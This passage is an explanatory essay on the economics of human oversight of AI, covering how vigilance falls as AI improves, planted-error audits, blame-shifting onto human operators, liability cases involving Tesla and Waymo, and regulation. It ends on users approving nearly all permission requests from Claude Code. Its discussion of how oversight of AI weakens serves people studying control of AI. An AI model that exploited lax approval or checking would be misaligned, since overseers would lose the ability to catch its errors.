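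Another option besides limiting accuracy is to improve how people share what they learn, which always raises welfare in the model. The argument for limiting accuracy is also weaker where AI can produce general knowledge itself, as in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. When the model includes this ability, general knowledge never disappears completely, though a more accurate AI still reduces it.

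Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that programmers have become less active on Stack Overflow, a site where they answer each other's questions, since they began asking AI instead. But their model contains no estimate of how fast knowledge shrinks, so a regulator can't use it to decide where to limit AI accuracy. Where AI errors also harm outsiders, society has a reason to want more accuracy, which weighs against such a limit.

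### What a firm would have to measure

A firm can work out whether its own people slacken too much by measuring how often they catch the AI's errors. Let E be the AI's reliability, q the share of its errors that people catch, and r the share of its correct recommendations that they wrongly overrule. The final decision is right with probability

E(1 − r) + (1 − E)q

and a small improvement in the AI changes this at the rate

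(1 − r − q) + (1 − E) × dq/dE − E × dr/dE

The first term is the gain if people behave as before. The second is the loss from catching fewer errors, and the third is usually a gain, because people who trust the AI more overrule it less when it is right. The rough figures for Dell'Acqua's better AI put r at about 0.22 and q at about 0.52, so the first term is only 0.26. This means that even with no slackening, the firm would gain about a quarter of a point from each extra point of AI accuracy.

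The case for restraint depends most on dq/dE, the change in error detection per point of AI accuracy. If people never overrule correct recommendations, the upgrade helps as long as detection falls by less than (1 − q)/(1 − E) points for each point of accuracy gained. When people catch half the AI's errors, this limit is 2.5 points for an AI that is right 80% of the time and 10 points for one that is right 95% of the time.

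A rational worker can reach this limit exactly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the benefit of checking as proportional to the AI's error rate. Under one of the paper's detection formulas, if each unit of checking is equally burdensome, the number of errors that slip through stays the same as the AI improves, until the worker stops checking. Suppose that number is 5 per 100 decisions. The worker then catches 75% of the errors when the AI is 80% accurate, half when it is 90% accurate and none when it is 95% accurate. Improving the AI from 80% to 95% therefore only saves the worker time, but beyond 95%, each percentage point of accuracy means one fewer error per 100 decisions.

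To measure how much its own staff slacken when the AI improves, a firm could randomly assign them a more or less accurate version, describe both versions identically except for the accuracy figure, and give staff cases whose right answers it already knows. If it has too few such cases, it can plant errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos and had experts review them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so planted errors need to resemble the AI's real ones. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI, so the firm should record final decisions as well as objections.

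The firm has to measure r too. If managers had those rates on a yes-or-no task and acted on every objection, they would make decisions worse whenever the AI was right more than about 81% of the time.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people catch common errors more easily, so the firm should plant few of them, which makes the test longer. To measure the difference in detection between two groups to within 5 percentage points, the firm needs roughly 770 errors in each group, or 7,700 cases per group if the AI is right 90% of the time. Dell'Acqua's two main groups saw only about 190 and 320 errors. The test should also run for months, since habits take time to form. It should end with a period without the AI, as the Norwegian trial did, to show whether people have merely slackened or have lost skill.

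## Whether vigilance can be paid for without a worse AI

A firm whose staff check less as the AI improves could pay them to keep checking. If that were cheap, the firm would lose its main reason for holding back the AI's reliability.

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that paying people to stay vigilant becomes more expensive as the AI gets better, because fewer checks find an error. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, even where a person and an AI together would do best, a rational firm may limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

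### What a bonus for accuracy costs

A simple calculation, which does not come from their paper, shows how all three responses can arise. Suppose the AI errs with probability p, and the worker catches an error with probability e at a personal cost of e²/2 dollars per case. The firm can't see e, so it pays a bonus w whenever the final output is right. The worker's expected payoff is

w(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

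Extra effort raises the chance of a bonus at a rate of p, so the worker stops where wp = e, and the firm has to offer

w = e/p

For the worker to catch half the errors, the bonus must be $5 a case when the AI errs 10% of the time and $50 when it errs 1% of the time. Nearly every output is right and earns the bonus, so average pay per case is $4.75 with the weaker AI and $49.75 with the better one. Checking prevents one error in every 20 cases with the weaker AI, so it is worth paying for only if an error costs the firm more than $95. With the better AI, it prevents one in every 200, and an error must cost more than $9,950. The threshold rises about a hundredfold because the bonus is ten times as large and there are a tenth as many errors to catch.

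Suppose an error costs the firm $1,000, and a large enough bonus would get the worker to catch every error.

| AI's error rate | Pay per case if the worker catches every error | Losses per case if nobody checks | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $100 | Pay for checking |
| 5% | $20 | $50 | Pay for checking |
| 2% | $50 | $20 | Rely on the AI |
| 1% | $100 | $10 | Rely on the AI |
| 0.5% | $200 | $5 | Rely on the AI |

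Cutting the error rate from 10% to 2% doubles the firm's lowest cost, from $10 to $20, so the firm would rather delay the upgrade or keep the worse AI. Once the error rate falls below 1%, the firm does better to upgrade and stop checking.

The table makes the weaker AI look better than it is, because it assumes that the person catches every error, which few people can do, and leaves out the labor that the AI saves. Taken literally, it implies that the firm should use no AI and pay a person $1 to do the whole job.

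### Paying for the AI's right answers

Catching half the errors costs the worker only 12.5 cents of effort per case, but with the better AI the firm pays $49.75. The worker keeps the difference as surplus, mostly because the AI was right anyway. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a similar effect in a model of investment, where a better AI raises the worker's surplus by making success more likely even when the worker shirks.

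The firm could recover the surplus if it could fine the worker or charge for the job. It could pay 37.5 cents a case and fine the worker $50 for each wrong output. The worker would make the same effort and average 12.5 cents a case after fines, just enough to cover that effort. Checking would then be worthwhile if an error cost more than $25, and a better AI could never leave the firm worse off. But the fine would be 133 times the pay for the case, which few employees could afford or would accept.

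*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* considers a milder charge, in which workers pay part of the cost of running the AI. They then take on fewer projects and put more effort into each. Charging them the full cost can raise profit when the AI is cheap or small. When it is expensive or large, the firm should pay more of the cost, or workers will use the AI too little.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* works out how fast pay must rise as errors become rarer. If pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs, average pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate. Under any rule that rewards only the accuracy of the final output, average pay for a worker who doesn't mind risk must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p. That logarithm only doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

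However, the proof requires one pay rule to work at every error rate. A firm that knows its AI's error rate can adjust the rule by judging cases in batches. With an error rate of 1%, it could pay about $82 if all 100 cases in a batch are right and nothing otherwise. A worker who catches half the errors gets this bonus 61% of the time, so average pay falls from $49.75 to about 50 cents a case. But a worker who makes the agreed effort still gets nothing for the other 39% of batches, and the batches have to grow as errors become rarer.

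Paying for corrections instead of accuracy is even cheaper. If the firm pays $50 each time the worker corrects an AI error, the worker has the same reason to check as before, but the firm pays only once in 200 cases. Average pay is 25 cents a case at any error rate. The firm also needs to verify only the outputs the worker changed. The paradox therefore depends heavily on firms paying for right answers that the AI would have given anyway.

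Paying workers for corrections has its own problems. When errors are rare, a worker may go months without a reward. Workers who earn money from AI errors also have less reason to tell the supplier how to fix them. And some corrections are hard to verify, such as a manager's decision to interview an applicant the AI rejected.

### Planting errors

A firm can make errors more common by planting some. Suppose it plants errors in 5% of cases. If the AI's own error rate is 10%, then 14.5% of the cases a worker reviews contain an error, planted or real. If the AI's error rate is 1%, about 6% do. The accuracy bonus needed to catch half the errors then rises from $3.45 to $8.40 as the AI improves, an increase of about 2.5 times, compared with ten times without planted errors.

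The mechanism in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, called sentinel auditing, goes further and pays a bonus only for planted errors that the worker corrects. If the firm plants errors in a share ρ of cases and pays b for each one corrected, the worker in the example chooses

e = ρb

The formula no longer includes the AI's own error rate. With a 5% rate of planted errors, a $10 bonus gets the worker to catch half the errors, however good the AI is. The table compares the average pay needed for this level of effort.

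| What the firm pays for | Average pay per case, AI errs 10% of the time | Average pay per case, AI errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Each right output | $4.75 | $49.75 |
| Each right output, with 5% planted errors | $3.20 | $8.15 |
| A batch with no errors (10 or 100 cases) | $0.48 | $0.50 |
| Each AI error corrected | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Each planted error corrected | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Paying workers to catch planted errors costs no more than paying them to catch real ones, and they get smaller, more frequent rewards. The firm also knows the right answer in advance. But it has to create the errors, and workers spend time on cases that produce nothing else of value.

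The guarantee holds only if workers can't tell which errors the firm has planted. Workers who could tell would check only those cases. Mere suspicion does less damage, because workers' effort on an ordinary case depends on how likely they think it is to contain a planted error. The paper suggests altering the AI's output by hand or reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. Real mistakes look natural, but a firm with a very good AI may have few of them.

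The paper tests its method on estimating averages and other statistics from data that people label with an AI's help. The method reached the same precision as standard approaches with about 80% less money on an opinion survey and about 70% less on protein data. It still did better when workers responded to pay only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the designer expected. But the workers were simulated and followed formulas much like the one above. The savings also come partly from choosing more carefully which cases to label. The experiments therefore show that the method works if people respond to planted errors as the theory assumes, but they did not test that assumption.

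### Planted threats at airports

Airports have planted errors for decades. Many use threat image projection, which inserts X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into images of passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. Screeners press a button when they suspect something and learn at once whether it was planted. In the European Union, screeners who detect too few planted threats must take extra training, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

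*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compares the screeners' scores on these with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, less than their scores on planted threats suggested, so a firm that judged its checking by planted errors would probably overrate it.

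The scores are also too noisy to base pay on unless each person sees many planted threats. Buser and colleagues measure reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. When average scores were below 90%, about 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 70%, which is enough to compare groups. For consequences that affect individuals, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80%, which took 214 planted threats on average, and ideally 90%, which took 481. By the last half-year, screeners were finding so many of the planted threats that reaching 90% would have taken more of them than anyone had seen.

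If errors were planted in 5% of cases, a hiring manager who handles 1,000 applications a year would see 50 planted errors a year and take over four years to reach 214. A firm with few cases per person could still use planted errors to compare teams or AI versions, but individual bonuses would reward luck as well as care.

Planted threats can also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for instance because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse where nobody would hide it. They judged 8% unrealistic when the threat was projected into a bag, and 65% when it was projected onto loose items in a tray. Screeners who see unrealistic images may learn to look for signs of a fake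 instead of a weapon. Planted errors in text or scores may be easier to disguise than planted guns, but a firm would have to test whether they are.

None of this shows that planting makes people better at finding real threats, because the airport had no comparison group without planted threats. The laboratory evidence is mixed. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare, so more frequent targets ought to help. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including adding other, more common targets. Only inserting short bursts in which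 targets were frequent and people got feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

Bursts work poorly with sentinel pay because workers who know the plants come on Monday mornings have no financial reason to check on Tuesday. A firm might therefore use bursts for training and scatter the paid plants at random.

### Bonuses for deciding without the AI

A firm could reward people for solving problems themselves instead of for catching errors. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) models a person who can accept an AI's answer or solve the problem alone. Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, and solving the problem takes effort equivalent to losing 1 penny. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should then accept any AI that is right at least 63% of the time, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. A bonus of 1.25 pence for each problem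 solved correctly without the AI would raise the threshold to 80%.

To test such bonuses, they gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they chose to classify the photograph themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they classified the photograph themselves when the AI had low confidence.

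| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer. But many people gamed the scheme by choosing to solve the problem and then entering the AI's answer. The rate was 45% with the bonus on every image, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with no bonus.

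The evidence on accuracy is much weaker than the reported significance tests suggest. The tests seem to be based on far more independent observations than 60 people per group can provide. Going by the effect sizes Holstein and colleagues report, chance could easily explain the overall differences, and even the gain of about 7 points on images where people usually beat the AI is not significant by conventional standards. The targeted bonus also made the work slower and more mentally demanding. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, compared with 16 per person with no bonus.

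If the gain on those images is real, it supports paying people for independence in cases where the AI is weak. Paying for independence in every case is harder to defend, because it rewards people for ignoring good advice or pretending to ignore it.

### An AI with known weak spots

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summary also recommends an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. When people can tell which tasks the AI is likely to fail at, the firm only has to pay for checking on those tasks.

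Two AIs might each err in 1% of cases, one at random and the other only in a tenth of cases that the worker can recognise, where it errs 10% of the time. Getting the worker to catch half the errors takes a $50 accuracy bonus on every case with the random AI, but only a $5 bonus on the recognisable tenth of cases with the predictable one. The average bonus paid per case falls from $49.75 to 48 cents.

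The firm should sometimes choose a less accurate AI, but only because its errors are easier to find. Suppose the predictable AI errs in 1.5% of cases, all of them within a recognisable 15% of cases, and an error costs $1,000. If the firm pays the worker to catch half of these errors, its total cost is $8.21 a case. The random AI errs less often but is too expensive to check with this kind of bonus, so its errors cost the firm $10 a case.

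In the discussion published by Wharton Human AI Research, Cachon describes knowing when to trust the AI as a "third skill", besides reviewing and fixing its output. A radiologist who knows which conditions the AI reads well can leave those to it and concentrate on the rest. He also says anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes. In the bonus calculation, halving the burden of checking halves the bonus, though cutting the error rate tenfold would still multiply the bonus by ten.

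People who aren't told where an AI is weak may guess wrong. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the idea that people expect an AI to struggle with whatever humans find hard. Yet an AI can outperform people on hard tasks and still miscount the letters in "strawberry". A recruiter with this expectation would check the AI's work on complicated CVs and accept its work on simple ones unchecked. The firm would do better to measure the AI's error rate on each kind of case and share the results with its staff. It would have to repeat this for every new version, because an update can fix old weaknesses and introduce new ones.

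### Comparing the remedies with a less reliable AI

A less reliable AI makes more errors, which can outweigh the benefit of greater vigilance. If an upgrade cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, keeping the old AI can be better only if people would catch more than 90% of its errors. Otherwise, at least as many errors get through as if the firm upgraded and nobody checked anything. Even the airport's trained screeners caught a smaller share than that in the covert tests.

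Small upgrades are riskier. If the error rate falls only from 10% to 8%, people who used to catch more than a fifth of the errors would let more through than before if they stopped checking. A firm facing a small upgrade has more reason to pay for vigilance or wait for a larger upgrade.

For the larger upgrade, planting errors compares well with keeping the old AI. Suppose the new AI errs in 1% of 1,000 real cases, each error loses the firm $1,000, and workers catch half the errors. To make planted errors 5% of all cases, the firm would add about 53 and pay about $260 in bonuses. Checking would prevent five real errors, saving $5,000, so it would be worthwhile if each planted error cost less than about $90 to create. Above that cost, the firm could leave the new AI unchecked and lose $10,000. With the old AI, workers who caught half the errors would still miss 50, a loss of $50,000 before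 bonuses.

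## Who pays for AI errors in practice, and what firms then spend

In the calculations so far, the firm bore the full loss from every uncaught error. A firm that can shift part of that loss to others has less reason to pay for vigilance or reliability. Critics of human oversight suspect that this happens often. Their strongest claim is that organisations keep a person in charge to absorb the blame, and that regulators who require this make a weak AI look acceptable.

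### The person who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes situations in which a human operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the system instead of the person.

One of her examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber's software misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own safety features whenever that software was driving. Yet the local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

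Technical standards can produce the same result. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot can't make sense of the situation in that time, the failure can only count as the pilot's.

Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and the two can fall on different parties. Uber quickly settled with the victim's family, while the driver was criminally convicted. Employers are generally liable for harm their employees negligently cause at work, so a firm usually can't make a hiring manager pay for a bad decision, though blaming the manager may still protect its reputation. The financial motive to shift responsibility to a human is stronger when that person is a customer, like a car owner, or an independent professional with separate insurance. Even then,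 in the theory of liability shares, the maker underinvests in reliability mainly if those users misjudge the product.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while showing its operators that it had delivered none. Elish notes that the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The operators could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months on the cases before the public heard of them.

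Overseers themselves may not accept responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI let them choose from all six possible actions or from only four, two or one. Those with one option felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, but they held the developer no more responsible. People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. A firm might therefore keep its overseers feeling responsible by adding a useless second option, which Faas and colleagues warn against. The experiment measured only how overseers judged responsibility, and a court might judge it differently.

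### Oversight as permission to use a weak tool

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviews 41 documents that call for such oversight, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. He argues that people can't reliably do the job these policies give them, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and suppliers blame whoever was operating the tool.

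After a facial recognition system in Detroit led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The system might still produce useful leads if detectives checked each one thoroughly, but the detectives would then be wholly responsible for accuracy.

Green's remedy applies to the reliability budget. He says officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides should improve it, or stop using it if they can't. He would also require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to publish evidence that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and then to win public approval. His cases show agencies relying on people to make up for poor tools, but not that the same agencies would have bought better tools without human overseers.

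Some of the guidance Green reviewed could discourage firms from making their AI more reliable. Under this guidance, an algorithm's decisions should count as fully automated if people agree with it too often. But a perfect reviewer would overrule 20% of the decisions of an AI that is right 80% of the time, and only 1% of the decisions of one that is right 99% of the time. The lower rate of disagreement makes the firm with the better AI look as if it has stopped checking. Planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them would show whether it has.

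### When oversight is a false safe harbor

Adding a person can also cost more than it saves. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, simulated 86.4 million tasks that a firm assigned to people, machines or both. The "safe harbor" in the title is a choice that seems financially safe, not a legal protection. A firm that uses people and machines together pays for both, but their joint performance is only the average of the two unless they improve each other's work.

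The table applies the model's formulas to illustrative inputs. A person and a machine each perform a hard task at 50% of the ideal. Full output is worth 0.5 after costs if a person produces it, 0.8 if a machine does and 0.3 if both do. Errors cost 0.8 times the shortfall from ideal performance.

| Who does the task | Performance | Value of output | Cost of errors | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
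| Person | 50% | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Machine | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Both, with no improvement | 50% | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.25 |
| Both, each improving the other's work | 80% | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Zanardelli's main experiment shows the same pattern. On hard tasks, people and machines working together did best if they improved each other's work and worst if they didn't. The poor result follows largely from the assumptions, since without that improvement their joint performance is an average, which can't beat the better of the two, and the firm pays for both. The simulation also uses invented performance data, so it can't show how often real oversight fails in this way.

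Zanardelli assumes that the firm pays for all errors. If a human signature lets the firm pass some of that cost on, oversight can be profitable even when it catches no errors. With the figures in the table, paying for such oversight as well as the machine is more profitable than using the machine alone once the signature shifts more than 62.5% of the cost of errors to someone else. A firm in that position would keep the overseer and would gain less from a more reliable machine. Whether real firms are in that position depends on how courts and regulators treat them.

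### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Cars offer the closest comparison between AI that leaves a person in charge and AI that doesn't. A driver assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes, but the person at the wheel must supervise it and is still legally the driver. A driverless taxi such as Waymo's has no such person, so its operator cannot share the blame with a driver.

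Tesla has argued in court that its drivers are responsible. It won the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot (Nayak, 2023, *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn’t at fault in first lawsuit*), but the defence failed in a case from Key Largo, Florida (Insurance Journal, 2026). In 2019, George McGee bent down to look for his phone while driving a Model S with Autopilot. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend were standing beside the SUV; she was killed and he was severely injured. Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

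In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash and the driver 67%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused an offer from the victims' lawyers to settle for $60 million. In February 2026, the judge declined to overturn the verdict.

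A company found one-third responsible therefore owes almost twice the total compensation for the harm. The excess could make up for crashes in which the company pays nothing. Assuming the compensation measures the harm correctly, Tesla would bear the full cost of such crashes on average if about 53% of them led to a verdict like this one and it paid nothing for the rest.

In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to cancel the award, or at least to limit the punitive part to three times the compensation. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Under that limit, Tesla would owe about $170 million, and the 53% would rise to 76%.

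Tesla has settled other cases before trial. One suit concerned a 2023 crash that also prompted a defect investigation (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). The crash killed a pedestrian in Arizona (Chen, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). Another suit concerned a Model S on Autopilot that hit a parked fire truck in California. The judge found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed misrepresentation claims to proceed, and Tesla then settled (IT之家, *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判*, 2026). The ruling matters for reliability because making users liable works worst when they overestimate the product.

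Drivers still take the blame for some crashes. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes one in Texas, where federal investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator. Buyers who feel misled also have trouble suing. A federal appeals court broke up a class action over Tesla's claims about self-driving, as Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports, and few owners would sue alone over the price of a feature.

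The rules on testing also differ. No US federal agency approves either kind of car before sale, but California requires separate permits to test and deploy driverless cars, along with proof that the company can pay $5 million in damages. It requires none of this for driver assistance. In October 2023, the state suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. GM stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. A driverless taxi company can lose its business over one crash, which may be a stronger reason to invest in safety than any claim for damages.

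Waymo reports that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025. Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles on Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, about nine times the distance it gives for the average American driver. These figures can't be compared because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and Tesla's figure measures the system together with the driver who corrects it.

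At first sight, the difference between Waymo's and Tesla's equipment seems to support the charge. Waymo's sixth-generation cars carry 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, which measure distance with lasers. Tesla relies on cameras in the cars whose owners supervise them. Elish also notes that Google's self-driving program, which became Waymo, gave up on cars that hand difficult situations to a person because it couldn't reasonably make the handover work. It then had to build a car that could handle those situations itself.

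But Tesla's driverless taxis also rely on cameras, so its choice of sensors seems to reflect its engineering strategy more than who is in charge. The businesses also differ. Waymo can spread the cost of its sensors over a taxi's many trips and limit service to areas it has mapped. Tesla sells cars to private owners, who drive them less and take them anywhere. Tesla doesn't publish its spending on driver assistance separately, so outsiders can't compare the two budgets.

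### Software that advises doctors and software that decides

American law on medical software requires less evidence when a professional makes the decision. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors has fallen outside the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for devices. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and the doctor must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation.

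In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its reading of this law. Its 2022 guidance had required software to offer the doctor a list of options to fall outside the device rules. Under the new guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Suppliers can sell such software without an FDA review of its accuracy.

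The exemption makes sense if doctors check the advice and can spot what the software missed. A warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the risk. The records company Epic made the system, and hundreds of hospitals used it without FDA review. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on the records of 27,697 patients in Michigan. It missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Epic later revised it.

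The FDA asked for much more from IDx-DR, software that diagnoses eye damage in people with diabetes from photographs of their eyes, without a specialist. Its maker had to test it in primary care clinics before the FDA authorised it in 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports that, in a trial of 900 patients, the software found 87% of the cases it was meant to find, just above the target of 85%. The maker also accepts liability for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance.

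This pair fits the charge better than the cars do, because the law ties the evidence to the doctor's role. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that role, because predicting sepsis means forecasting how a patient's condition will change, which is harder than judging eye damage from a photograph, as specialists can do. The ban on analysing images also matters. Software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray needs FDA clearance even though a radiologist makes the diagnosis, so leaving the decision to a doctor doesn't always spare a supplier the cost of testing.

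### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, makes an employer's duties depend on who decides. It covers only hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers using such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. An employer has none of these duties if its recruiters treat the score as just one factor among several.

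Few employers seem to think that the law covers them. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. A missing audit doesn't prove a violation, since the employer may not use such a tool or may have decided that its recruiters keep enough discretion for the law not to apply, and outsiders can't tell which.

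The city also has trouble telling which companies comply with the law. Its staff reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's office audited the law's enforcement in 2025 and found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The law thus gives employers a reason to say that a person decides, whatever happens in practice. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed had kept the final say but still advanced the AI's candidates almost blindly. The law doesn't make a firm that automates buy a more accurate tool, however. The audit compares the tool's selection rates by sex and race, so a tool that picked applicants at random would do well on it. The compliance studies also didn't measure what employers spent on their tools or how accurate those tools were.

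Suppliers may end up paying for some errors even when a recruiter formally decides. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a rejected applicant to sue Workday, which makes hiring software, for discrimination, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. An applicant whom a tool rejected because of an ordinary mistake would have no such claim.

### What European law requires

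The European Union's AI Act addresses part of Green's criticism by requiring both oversight and accuracy. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI, which includes most hiring tools, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard its output or stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. Gaube and colleagues write that the oversight is for risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. A developer therefore can't defend a needlessly inaccurate tool by pointing to the person who checks it.

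It is hard to predict how much this will change spending, because Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Both articles were due to apply to high-risk AI from August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. They would now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

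Some duties under the Act also depend on the AI's role. A tool for a listed use such as hiring can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only prepares files for a person. Tools that profile people are never exempt, so one that ranks applicants by their personal traits doesn't qualify. European courts look at real authority as well as formal authority. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies on it heavily, even though the lender makes the final choice.

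The revised Product Liability Directive will have more effect on who pays. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect causes injury, damage to property or loss of private data, the maker must pay even if it was not careless. A wrong answer doesn't by itself prove a defect, but courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect when the technology makes proof too difficult.

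The directive also weakens the moral crumple zone. A maker's liability to the victim stays the same even if a third party contributed to the harm. If defective software misses a tumor and a radiologist carelessly approves its report, the patient can claim full compensation from the maker, which may then try to recover part of that money from the hospital. But an injured user's own carelessness can reduce the payment, so an inattentive driver who crashes may bear part of the loss.

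Rejected job applicants gain nothing from the directive, because it doesn't cover the loss of a job. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, could have helped some of them by making it easier to obtain evidence about a high-risk AI and, in some cases, by presuming that a firm's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October. Applicants who suffer discrimination must rely on national law, and firms still mostly leave applicants' losses out of account when they set their reliability budgets.

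In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing American law can handle most AI harms with specific changes. One is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Makers are generally liable for manufacturing defects even if they were careful, but a victim who blames the design usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. The change would give makers a stronger reason to spend on training data, whoever made the final decision.

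### AI agents that stop asking for approval

An AI agent that acts on a user's computer can ask for permission before each step or act alone. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks before it changes files or runs commands. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic's account of what it built when it let users skip these requests, reports that users approved 93% of them. Some of those approvals were surely right, but people who approve nearly everything tend to stop reading the requests.

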